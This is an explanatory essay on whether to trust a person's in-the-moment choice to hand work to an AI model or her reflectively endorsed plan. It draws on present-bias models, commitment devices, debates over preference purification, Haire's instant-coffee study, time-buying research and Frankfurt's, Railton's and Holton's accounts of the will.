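# Choosing Convenience in the Moment and Endorsing It on Reflection

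## One choice, several explanations

A convenience technology is a tool or service that saves time or effort by doing a task a person could do. Examples include dishwashers, calculators, and AI assistants that draft text or write code. People hand a task over when they let such a tool do it; economists also call this outsourcing or delegating. Usually the reason is obvious, but sometimes a person hands over a task when it falls due and, thinking about it at a calmer time, favours doing it by hand. Philosophers have argued about such conflicts since Plato, economists have modelled them since the 1950s, and the people who build AI systems that learn from human choices now face the same problem.

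An analyst decides on Sunday to write Thursday's report herself because she wants the skill, but on Thursday she has an AI system write it. Her Sunday decision looks like a considered preference, meaning what a person favours when informed, thinking it over, and away from the immediate pull of the options. Her Thursday decision is an in-the-moment choice, meaning whatever a person picks when the task is due and the effort has to come now. At least four explanations fit the conflict between them.

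### Four explanations of Thursday

She may also prefer, on reflection, to have the machine write the report. In that case, Sunday's plan was a passing ambition, or something she felt she was supposed to want. If a friend asked her a month later whether she was glad the machine wrote it, she would sincerely say yes.

Or she gave in to temptation. On Thursday she still thought the practice was worth the effort, but she would have had to make the effort right away for a benefit that was months off. By Friday she wished she had written it.

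She may also have misjudged how much time or effort the tool would save or add. This error, called miscalibration, can lead to a choice she regrets even without any temptation. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured it on 24 small tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. One group of participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and another group did them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds a task, but the real saving was 7.5. The predictions were about right for unaided work but too low for work with the chatbot, which took 86.2 seconds instead of the predicted 43.3 because participants had to write a prompt and read the answer. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot slowed participants down by 10 seconds. All of these tasks take under five minutes, so the size of the error probably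 does not carry over to a whole report, where an AI system may save hours. But an analyst can make the same kind of mistake, for instance by forgetting that she will have to check every figure in the AI's draft.

The last possibility is that her circumstances changed and she revised her plan for good reason. Suppose the client moved the deadline from five o'clock to noon. Crawford (2015), in the lecture slides *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, explains how economists distinguish such cases. New information can change which action a consistent person prefers, but not her preferences over plans that already allow for that information. If asked on Sunday what to do if the deadline moved to noon, the analyst would have said that she should hand the report over. On Thursday she is following that plan, though she never stated it.

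An observer sees the same request typed into a chat window in all four cases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A statistical model could predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

### Wanting, judging and binding oneself

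On Sunday the analyst wants a finished report, and she also wants to be someone who feels like writing it. The second is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about her own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of what a person is, and an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a lecture on him gives the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work. The analyst's wish on Thursday to be rid of the report is an ordinary first-order desire, and she can act on it while still having the second-order one.

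Akrasia is acting freely and knowingly against one's own judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Donald Davidson's stricter version: the agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges, as she acts, that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The analyst acts akratically if she opens the chatbot on Thursday afternoon while thinking that she ought to write the report herself. If by then she has come to think that handing it over is best, she has only changed her mind, however firmly she thought otherwise on Sunday. Some philosophers deny that akrasia happens. R. M. Hare, for example, held that a person who can do what she says she ought to do, but does something else, did not fully mean what she said.

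A change of mind can still be a failure. Richard Holton, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, thinks that ordinary talk of weak will is about abandoned resolutions, meaning intentions people form to withstand inclinations they expect to feel. Someone who expects to feel sluggish tomorrow, and so resolves to run anyway, shows weakness if she stays home because she feels sluggish, but not if she stays home because she has broken her leg. By this standard, tiredness is a poor excuse for the analyst if she made her plan on Sunday because she is always tired on Thursdays, but the moved deadline is a good one. Holton adds that no description of her psychology will settle every case, because part of the question is whether it was reasonable for her to revise. Telling temptation from good revision is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and two honest observers may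 disagree.

People who doubt they will keep to a plan sometimes restrict their own choices in advance. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define a commitment device as an arrangement that helps a person keep to a plan by making some of her future choices less attractive or ruling them out. A hard commitment carries a real penalty, as when the analyst promises to pay a colleague $100 if she uses the AI system on Thursday. A soft commitment risks only some embarrassment, as when she blocks out the afternoon in her calendar under the words "my report". Cancelling her AI subscription to save money would not count as a commitment device, even though it limits Thursday's options in the same way, because her purpose is not to keep to a plan.

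A value-learning system is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on the result. If the analyst's assistant learns from choices, it will infer from Thursday's request that she likes to hand reports over, and it may offer to write the next one before she asks. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. If the assistant had learned from what she said on Sunday instead, it would have inferred the opposite. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two sources using gambles for money. They gave one AI agent a person's 13 earlier choices and another agent the same person's written instructions. The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the person's new choices, against 71% for the agent with the instructions. However, both scores measure how well an agent predicts people's later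 choices, and in the analyst's case the doubt is whether her choice reflects what she wants.

### Present bias in numbers

The standard economic account of temptation is present bias, the extra weight that people give to costs and benefits that arrive now. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, a paper of 1999, introduce it with an unpleasant chore. Asked in February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of it on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most people are inclined to put it off and do the eight hours. A single factor β, somewhere between 0 and 1, captures this pattern:

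$$U = u(\text{now}) + \beta \times (\text{sum of discounted later utilities})$$

Here *u* is how good or bad a moment is for the person, and β multiplies the utility of every later moment. "Discounted" refers to ordinary impatience, which shrinks later utilities at a constant rate. In this example, which leaves out ordinary impatience, the effort of writing the report scores −5 for the analyst on the day, the practice is worth 8 to her later, β is 0.6, and handing the report over scores 0.

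On Sunday both the effort and the practice lie in the future, so β applies to both. Writing the report herself scores 0.6 × (8 − 5) = +1.8, and she plans to write it. On Thursday the effort is immediate, so it counts in full, while the practice is still in the future. Writing now scores 0.6 × 8 − 5 = −0.2, and she hands the report over. She has learned nothing new about the report or herself, and her choice changes only because the effort is now immediate.

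She only narrowly departs from her plan. With a β of 0.625 she would be indifferent on Thursday, and a higher β or an effort cost of 4.7 instead of 5 would have kept her to the plan. With β equal to 1, the score is +3 on both days and she never switches. Ordinary impatience cannot produce the reversal either, because viewing the choice from Sunday instead of Thursday shrinks the cost and benefit by the same proportion, which cannot turn a positive score negative. Ordinary impatience also fits behaviour badly over long periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, calculate that a person who cared just 1% more about today than about tomorrow, at a constant rate, would care about 40 times more about today than about a day one year away.

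There is decent experimental evidence for the pattern. Crawford reports a study of very thirsty people in which 60% chose juice now over twice as much juice in five minutes. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% chose the smaller, earlier drink. In another study, 66% of participants chose a lowbrow film to watch that night, but only 29% chose one for a night in the second week. Experiments that use money are less reliable, because β applies to when people feel discomfort or pleasure, and being paid on Tuesday may not change how they feel that day. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite a direct comparison that found present bias when people chose when to do unpleasant work, but none when they chose when to receive money. The result for work is more relevant to the analyst, because she is avoiding effort on Thursday.

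The formula scores her options each day, and she takes the one that scores higher. We can't tell from the formula whether she is akratic, because it doesn't include whether she thinks on Thursday that she is making a mistake.

It also leaves out the strain of resisting. In the β model an option she turns down costs her nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, add a self-control cost, the burden of resisting a tempting option, which a person bears even when she succeeds. They let *u* rank the options as she would if she could bind herself in advance and *v* measure how tempting each one is, and they value a whole menu *A* of options at

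$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Suppose writing the report has *u* = 3 and *v* = 0, and handing it over has *u* = 0 and *v* = 2. With both options open, she compares 3 with 2 and writes the report, but the menu is worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to her. If the AI system had been switched off, the menu would have been worth 3. So she can do what she planned and still be worse off because the tool was there. If the *v* of handing it over were 4, she would hand the report over, and the menu would be worth 0 to her.

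### Whether she sees it coming

Two people with the same β can behave differently, depending on what they expect of themselves. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's terms, a naive person believes that her future self will share her present preferences, while a sophisticated person knows exactly how those preferences will change. The naive analyst scores the report at +1.8 on Sunday, assumes she will write it, and is surprised on Thursday when her score has dropped to −0.2. The sophisticated analyst works out Thursday's score on Sunday. The textbook chapter *Sophisticated present bias* describes naive people as planning forward from today, and sophisticated people as starting from the last decision and reasoning back.

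Only the sophisticated analyst has any use for a commitment device, and a mild penalty is enough. To keep her writing, a penalty she would feel on Thursday has to exceed 0.2. If she would feel it only later, she multiplies it by β too, so it has to exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33.

O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a person who must write a report on one of four Saturdays and will miss that night's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is one half. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. The same reasoning repeats on the next two Saturdays, so the naive person misses the best film. The sophisticated person foresees that waiting past the second Saturday means waiting until the fourth, and so writes the report on the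 second.

Foresight does not always help. When the pleasure comes first and the drawback later, a sophisticated person may give in early because she expects to give in eventually. The analyst, for example, might hand the report over on Sunday rather than hold out for four more days.

Most people seem to fall in between. Crawford describes a course for executives in which 51 participants could set their own deadlines for three papers, with a grade penalty for lateness. They didn't have to choose any date before the end of term, but 37 did, which suggests some sophistication. Their grades averaged 86, against 89 in another section where the teachers imposed evenly spaced deadlines, so perhaps the deadlines they chose weren't strict enough. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that what looks like a commitment may be a mistake, since a person who keeps buying snacks in small packets may be guarding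 against her appetite, or may just keep wrongly predicting that she won't be hungry.

### Two questions

The analyst's request on Thursday does not by itself show which of the four explanations is true. Whether an observer can tell depends largely on what else they can find out, such as what she expected the tool to save and how she feels about the choice afterwards.

The other question is whether to go by the analyst's judgment on Thursday, her judgment on Sunday, or neither alone. Bryan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Rachel, a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. Whether the contract is good for her depends on whether she is better informed when she plans the run or while she is running. Her choices can't settle that, because they contradict each other. While running, she knows how much it hurts, and people forget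 pain, so her plan isn't necessarily the better-informed choice. Similarly, the analyst knows on Thursday how tired she is, which she was only guessing at on Sunday.

Even people who favour reflective preferences have to say when the reflection takes place. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour a long-run view, based on how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future. This is roughly the analyst's view on Sunday. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for how AI systems should treat preferences that change over time, uses whether people still support what happened when they look back with the preferences they have at the end. That could mean the analyst's view next spring, after a winter of reports she did not write, when she may no longer want the skill.

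## The case for trusting the choice people actually make

Some economists would let the analyst's choice on Thursday stand, whether or not they think it was wise. They think nobody, including the analyst on Sunday, knows enough about what she "really" wants to overrule her when the report is due. Studies of how people talk about convenience, and of how little some of them use it, also give this view some support.

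### The search for an error-free chooser

Many behavioural economists treat a choice like Thursday's as a mistake. They try to work out what the person would have chosen without it and count that as her preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this method preference purification and argue against it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. One of their main targets is *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend arranging options so that people tend to pick better ones. For Thaler and Sunstein, a better choice is roughly what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

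People's choices often vary for no good reason, and it is hard to say which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who already had the mug and could sell it back, wanted $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In another experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy ones in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Immediate temptation can't explain the difference, because nobody would get their snack for a week. Being rested on Sunday could affect the analyst's plan in the same way, since a rested person may find it hard to give a tired person's reasons their proper weight.

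Purification requires an underlying preference that stays the same while all this varies. Infante and colleagues say that economists have assumed such a preference without finding it. In effect, they picture a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts the information reaching the agent and interferes with its decisions. Economists explain the shell's faults in detail, but not how the agent reasons. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar complaint in 1996, pointing out that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

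Infante and colleagues doubt that defenders can find the inner agent in "System 2", the slow and reflective half of the mind in Kahneman's later work, with the fast and automatic "System 1" as the shell. System 2 evolved later, and its main function may be to assist when System 1 runs into difficulty. A process that evolved for that purpose need not have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

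They make the point with a thought experiment. Joe is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has all Joe's feelings, but also perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control, so his choice should reveal what Joe really prefers. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose, though, that no calculation settles how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, so he has no reason to rank either food above the other. He still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent one, and following it breaks no rule of reasoning. His choice therefore depends on the display too, and the cafeteria can't use it to find out which display Joe would want.

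An analyst with the same powers would know on Thursday how much skill the practice would add and how unpleasant the afternoon would be. But she might still find nothing that determines how many unpleasant afternoons the skill is worth.

The argument works only if the ranking is open. If SuperReasoner concludes that the fruit is better, he has the self-control to take it. An akratic analyst also reaches a conclusion but fails to act on it. Some philosophers think that acting against one's judgement is occasionally right, but that is a separate argument. The critique is therefore strong against an economist who calls the analyst mistaken because her two choices conflict, but much weaker when the analyst herself judges her choice mistaken as she makes it.

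### Whether more thought would settle it

It is tempting to say that the analyst should just think harder. Infante and colleagues discuss someone who did, the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage considered two imaginary choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

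Like many people, he preferred the certain money in the first case and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Together these choices violate the axioms of his own theory of rational choice. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets. In each case, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered. Both choices depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he would not, reversed his second choice, and said he had corrected an error.

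Infante and colleagues disagree. Savage had found a third situation in which he felt surer, and had let it decide between the other two. There's nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think his line of thought led to the one correct answer. If the analyst reconsiders on Saturday, she too may only be adding a third opinion.

Economists also purify preferences by calculation. They fit a formula to a person's choices, set the bias terms to the values they would have for a rational person, and use the adjusted formula to work out the person's preferences. For the analyst, this would mean setting β to 1, which gives writing the report a score of +3 on both days.

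Infante and colleagues examine a proposal of this kind for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The proposal's formula allows for people who treat the step from a 99% chance to certainty as bigger than the step from 10% to 11%, and the proposal corrects this as if it were an error about probabilities. But people who choose this way in Savage's problem have just read the correct probabilities and could presumably repeat them if asked. They choose as if they had false beliefs, which is different from having them. Similarly, a β of 0.6 may describe the analyst's choices well without showing that she ever reached a score of +3 and then lost sight of it. Infante and colleagues accept the correction as a convenience for a doctor who has to act on inconsistent answers, as long as nobody claims to have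 discovered what the patient wanted all along.

They also accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because it is safe to assume that everyone prefers to pay less. Some miscalibration is like this. A person who uses a chatbot only to save time, and ends up ten seconds slower, has made a mistake whatever her tastes. Trusting people's choices is therefore compatible with correcting errors like these.

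*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, or how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, or whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only the structural kind. If so, economists don't have to assume a perfect reasoner inside each person, which would answer the complaint about psychology. But I doubt that coherence alone could decide the analyst's case, since she could become coherent by dropping either verdict.

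### Opportunity in place of preference

Sugden's own proposal does not rely on hidden preferences. His 2004 paper *The opportunity criterion* sets out a standard for judging economies that does not require anyone's preferences to be coherent. It starts from the intuition that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. He developed the idea in his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*. According to *Taking psychology seriously*, a critical article, the book holds that more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not her decisions reveal well-ordered preferences.

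The same reasoning applies to the analyst, who can't be sure on Sunday what she will want on Thursday. While the AI system is available, she can write the report herself or hand it over. If someone takes the system away, she loses the opportunity to hand over the report, and we can see this without deciding which of her verdicts is the true one. To show that the loss does her no harm, someone would have to show that Thursday's wish was an error, which means searching again for a preference nobody has found.

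The criterion gives priority to her choice on Thursday because that is when she can use the opportunity. She remains free to follow Sunday's plan, but it must not prevent her from getting what she wants on Thursday. This does not make Thursday's choice rational. She may be tired, or swayed by where the button is, and a friend may reasonably tell her she is making a mistake. If she takes responsibility for the choice, she can regret it on Friday without thinking that somebody should have stopped her.

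The argument also depends on whom economists should advise. Welfare economists usually advise an imaginary planner who wants to do people good and so needs to know what is good for them. Infante and colleagues suggest advising citizens instead, and treating public decision-makers as the citizens' agents. A citizen who knows that her choices vary with circumstances might still want her agents to respect those choices.

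### Instant coffee and the charge of laziness

Sunday's plan also deserves less weight if the analyst made it partly for appearances. The classic evidence that choosing convenience can look bad comes from Mason Haire's 1950 study of instant coffee, which is described in detail in *List Valence and Haire's Shopping List Projective Technique* (Anderson, 1975). When Haire asked people who didn't use instant coffee what they disliked about it, most said the flavour. He suspected that this answer was a cover for other reasons, so he tried an indirect method.

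He wrote two shopping lists, each with hamburger, bread, carrots, baking powder, tinned peaches and potatoes. The fifth item was Nescafé instant coffee on one list and a pound of Maxwell House ground coffee on the other. Fifty people read each list, without knowing about the other, and described the personality and character of the woman who had bought the groceries.

| Description of the buyer | Ground coffee | Instant coffee |
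|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 4% | 48% |
| Poor planner | 12% | 48% |
| Thrifty | 16% | 4% |
| Spendthrift | 0% | 12% |
| Good wife | 16% | 4% |
| Not a good wife | 0% | 16% |

Haire concluded that people looked down on instant coffee because it saved labour. The stigma seems to have faded within about twenty years. Sheth's *Projective Attitudes Toward Instant Coffee in Late Sixties* draws on studies from 1966 and 1967. According to Anderson, the differences in those studies were much smaller, and only "lazy" was still statistically significant. In 1968, two other researchers repeated Haire's study as closely as they could and found no significant difference on any of his six descriptions. In a Norwegian version from 1971, only one of nineteen descriptions, "spendthrift", distinguished the two buyers.

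The original result is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. The lists differed in brand as well as in type of coffee. In a second experiment, Haire added a ready-made pie mix to some lists. The share of respondents who called the ground-coffee buyer lazy rose from 11% to 25%, as he expected. But the share for the instant-coffee buyer fell from 62% to 40%, which is odd if a second convenience product should make her look lazier. However, only 20 people read each list with the pie mix.

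In *The Validity of Haire's Shopping List Projective Techniques*, Anderson (1978) tested the method with 60 married women, using sirloin steak and beef kidneys in place of the two coffees. The impression each food gave of its buyer depended on what else was on the list. Anderson concluded that the method may not be a valid way to find out what people associate with a single product.

So the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the 44-point gap on "lazy" is hard to attribute to chance, and a 1957 study that asked housewives directly about coffee users broadly agreed with Haire, except on thrift. Because Haire's respondents were judging a stranger, their answers show that convenience carried a stigma but don't show that any of them avoided instant coffee because of it.

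This gives the analyst a reason to examine Sunday's plan, but not to dismiss it. She could ask whether she would still want to write the report if nobody, including her manager, could find out who wrote it. If she would, because she wants the skill, Haire's study gives her no reason to doubt her plan.

### Buying too little time

People may also use convenience less than would be good for them. In *Buying time promotes happiness*, Whillans, Dunn and colleagues (2017) asked 6,271 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands whether they paid others to do tasks they disliked. About 28% did so in a typical month, and they were slightly more satisfied with their lives than the rest, by 0.24 standard deviations. A survey like this can't establish that buying time caused the difference, because people who are already more satisfied may be more likely to buy time.

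The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 60 working adults in Vancouver spent $40 on saving time one weekend and $40 on a material purchase on another. According to the BBC report *Time, not material goods, 'raises happiness'*, some had lunch delivered to work or paid neighbours' children to run errands, while the material purchases included wine, clothes and books. People felt happier after the time-saving purchase. Whillans's dissertation, *Exchanging cents for seconds* (2017), attributes part of the benefit of buying time to feeling less rushed. It also reports a study in which guilt undermined the benefit, so a stigma like the one Haire described may make convenience less pleasant.

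Few people seem to seek this benefit out. Just under half of 818 millionaires paid no one to do tasks they disliked, according to a passage from the paper in The Billfold's *We're Happier if We Pay Someone Else to Do Our Chores* (2017). Some respondents might have forgotten purchases that saved them time, so the researchers also asked 98 working adults how they would spend a $40 windfall. The University of British Columbia's *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* reports that only 2% named something that would save time.

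One possible reason is that people expect to have more time in the future than they have now. In Behavioral Scientist's *To Promote Happiness, Choose Time Over Money*, the researchers say they are exploring whether this expectation leads people to buy too little time. If the analyst makes this mistake on Sunday, she plans for a freer Thursday than she will get, and by Thursday she knows how busy she is.

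Lok and Dunn (2022) found a weaker link in a larger follow-up, *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*. They analysed a survey of 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan from a financial company, most of whom were living from paycheck to paycheck. People who bought time were only 0.10 standard deviations happier than those who didn't, and the link was not significant within any single income bracket. Buying time was linked to greater happiness among people who said they valued money over time, but those who said they valued time over money were about equally happy whether they bought time or not. If stated values were a good guide to who benefits, one would expect the opposite, though this is again only a correlation.

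These studies only partly support the view that people's choices deserve trust. If people would be happier buying more time, their current choices leave them worse off. The findings do count against assuming that people always err towards too much convenience, and so against an assistant or planner that only ever pushes them towards effort. But even that conclusion depends on treating reported happiness as the measure of a good choice. Infante and colleagues warn against this, because people's answers about their happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

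The findings also don't transfer easily to the analyst, because the survey was about chores people disliked and had little reason to practise, whereas she wants the skill that comes from writing the report.

### Framing, profit and tied hands

If the position of a button decides whether the analyst hands over her report, respecting her choice may just mean deferring to whoever placed the button. Thaler and Sunstein make this argument about the cafeteria. The director has to put some food at the front, and customers whose choices depend on the display have no settled preference for her to respect, so she may as well put the healthy food first.

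Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, disputes the claim that such nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". He finds two meanings in the phrase. The broad meaning covers many nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. The narrow meaning covers far fewer, because it requires that people really do want to make the choices they are nudged towards. This is a good reply to a planner who claims to know what customers want, but it is less useful to the cafeteria director, who still has to arrange the counter. Cake and fruit are both available in either arrangement, so a standard based on opportunity gives her little reason to prefer one. The designer of an AI assistant has the same problem with any default setting.

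A related worry is that firms will profit from people's inconsistency. Sugden answers with a mathematical result he first presented in a 2003 working paper, *The responsibility criterion*. He models an economy in which rational traders compete to make money from consumers who are not rational, and shows that in equilibrium the economy still satisfies his criterion.

Suppose the analyst would pay $20 on Thursday for a draft that costs $5 to produce. If nobody sells one, a new firm can profit by doing so, and if a firm charges $18, a rival can undercut it. Competition therefore tends to give her the draft at close to its cost, whether or not she wants the same thing on Thursday as on Sunday.

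The result answers the claim that markets only work for consistent people. But it relies on competition, and the energy tariffs show that real customers often miss the cheapest offer when prices are complicated. The result also concerns what people are able to buy, not how their purchases turn out. An economy could meet the standard even if the analyst bought a cheap draft every Thursday for ten years and regretted every one.

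People who ask to have options removed are the hardest cases for Sugden. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the analyst is better off with the AI system switched off, because she no longer has to resist it. By Sugden's standard, removing an option cannot improve her position. When the responsible person he describes is unsure what she will want later, she does not restrict her choices in advance. Critics doubt that everyone would accept this person as a model, and people who pay for commitment devices apparently do not.

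Sugden can say that people should also be free to buy commitment devices. But the device only works if somebody holds the analyst to it on Thursday, when she wants to be let out, and at that point his criterion supports letting her out. Infante and colleagues concede that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having a far-sighted self in conflict with a short-sighted one. They are more sceptical about extending that model to everyday inconsistency, but a person who has tried for months to stop handing over her reports looks more like the drug user than like Joe in the cafeteria.

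*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but says it doesn't make enough use of what psychologists know. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends putting opportunity ahead of welfare and of particular parts of well-being, such as health or a feeling of agency. He bases this defence on the book's contractarian approach, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to from her own point of view. This defence works best for people who want to keep their options open. An analyst who on Sunday wants the AI system switched off, and still wants it off on Thursday while she struggles not to use it, has no obvious reason to agree to put opportunity first.

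## The case for trusting what people endorse on reflection

An analyst who wants the AI system switched off even as she types her request has conflicting wishes about the report, but she sides with one of them. Many philosophers think we should go by that wish when judging what she really wants. Some say it is more truly her own, and others say reflection is a better guide to what is good for her.

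### Three users of a writing assistant

The best-known version of the first idea comes from Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, and a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He calls this a second-order volition, and he calls the desire that does move a person her will.

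Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same craving and all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his craving for it. Frankfurt counts all animals and small children as wantons, and thinks that adults act wantonly some of the time.

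Three people who type the same request into a writing assistant can differ in the same ways.

The analyst is the unwilling user. She wants to be rid of the report, but she also wants to write it, and the second desire is the one she wants to act on. On Frankfurt's account she identifies with that desire, so her request goes against her will even though it satisfies the other one. The comparison with Frankfurt's unwilling addict is imperfect, because he can't resist and she could have closed the chat window. But Frankfurt says much the same about someone who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to move him and is moved by a different desire.

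A consultant who hands over the writing of every report, and likes being someone who does, is a willing user. If he began to enjoy writing, he would regard it as a bad habit. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, although his will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. The consultant has no such craving, so his will may be free as well. Someone who thinks writing would be good for him can tell him so, but can't claim that it is what he really wants.

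A clerk who gives an AI whatever tasks feel tedious that day is a wanton user, in Frankfurt's sense. He may write excellent prompts and compare the drafts carefully, but he has never asked whether he wants to delegate tasks because they are tedious. Since he has no view on this, Frankfurt's theory gives an observer no basis for questioning his request. A lot of everyday use is probably like this, since few people have a view about whether they want to want a calculator.

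In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) later made it easier to count as siding with a desire. He now thought that people accept most of their desires by default, often without noticing, and that even weary resignation counts as acceptance. The clerk could therefore count as accepting his dislike of tedium. Frankfurt also distinguished accepting a desire from caring about its object. A person may willingly flick away a crumb and not mind if the wish to do so disappeared. If she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it, and she tries to revive the desire when it fades. So it would help to ask the analyst how she would feel if, by next spring, she no longer wanted to write her own reports. If the prospect doesn't bother her, she cares less about writing them than Sunday's plan suggests.

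### An adviser who knows everything

The willing addict shows that a desire can be fully a person's own and still be bad for her. Peter Railton's account of what is good for a person, in *Facts and Values* (1986), also relies on second-order desires. Roughly, her good is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her situation and made no errors in reasoning.

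The informed version of the analyst is advising the actual one, not following her own tastes. She already knows everything about writing reports, so she has no need to practise, but she might still want the actual analyst, who lacks the skill, to want the practice.

Her advice may differ from Sunday's plan, because she has full information, including how tired the analyst is on Thursday and how dull the work will be. If the client never reads the reports and the skill will be useless in two years, she would presumably advise handing the reports over.

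Nobody can consult this adviser, so the analyst's actual view on a Sunday is only evidence of what the adviser would want. Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner also poses a problem for this account, because even all the facts might not determine how many unpleasant afternoons the skill is worth. A defender of Railton can accept this and reply that neither choice is a mistake if full information leaves the two options tied, and that in many ordinary cases the facts will support one option over the other.

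### Plans made for bad afternoons

Richard Holton's view that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily also supports Sunday's plan. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop, he is akratic, but most people wouldn't call him weak. Ordinary usage may be messier, since the experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that several factors affect how people apply the term, and that neither acting against one's judgement nor abandoning a resolution fully captures it.

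Some resolutions should be abandoned. Holton's example is a person who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one. Persisting would be stubborn. It would also be stubborn for the analyst to keep a vow, made on a whim, to use no software for a month after she has spent an evening alphabetizing 400 references.

Her plan to write the reports herself has a better reason behind it, but there is a familiar excuse for breaking it. One report adds very little to her skill, so on any given Thursday she can truthfully say that skipping it will do no harm. Holton discusses a young smoker in the same position. The smoker has good reason to quit soon, but today's cigarette won't hurt her much, and if she had resolved to quit next week, there would be nothing wrong with smoking it. Only her resolution to quit today seems to count against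 it. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that people can't create a reason to do something just by intending to do it.

Holton's answer depends on the difference between revising a resolution and reconsidering it. If the smoker reopened the question, she might reasonably decide to smoke, but it can also be reasonable not to reopen it. Ginet explains in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that this is because it is sensible to have a general habit of leaving a resolution alone unless something new and relevant comes up. The moved deadline therefore gives the analyst a better reason to reconsider her plan than tiredness she expected. This argument gives Sunday's plan some authority without assuming that she is wiser on Sundays.

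### When temptation changes the judgement

So far the analyst has still believed on Thursday that she ought to write the report, but people who give in to temptation often stop believing that they ought to resist. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes Holton's claim that "temptation normally induces judgment shift", meaning that the tempted person comes to think that giving in is best. She may return to her original view once the temptation has passed. Holton's explanation, as Liberman reports it, is that the person foresees that she will probably give in, and it is uncomfortable to believe both that she will do something and that she shouldn't. The easiest way to end the discomfort is to stop believing that she shouldn't. Holton thinks that addicts are usually different, and go on taking the drug while judging that they ought not to.

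Judgement shift is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on what people endorse. If someone asks the analyst at four o'clock on Thursday whether she really wants to hand the report over, she may sincerely say yes, and add that she is happy to be the kind of person who does. Her answer then sounds just like the consultant's, but by Friday she may no longer agree with it.

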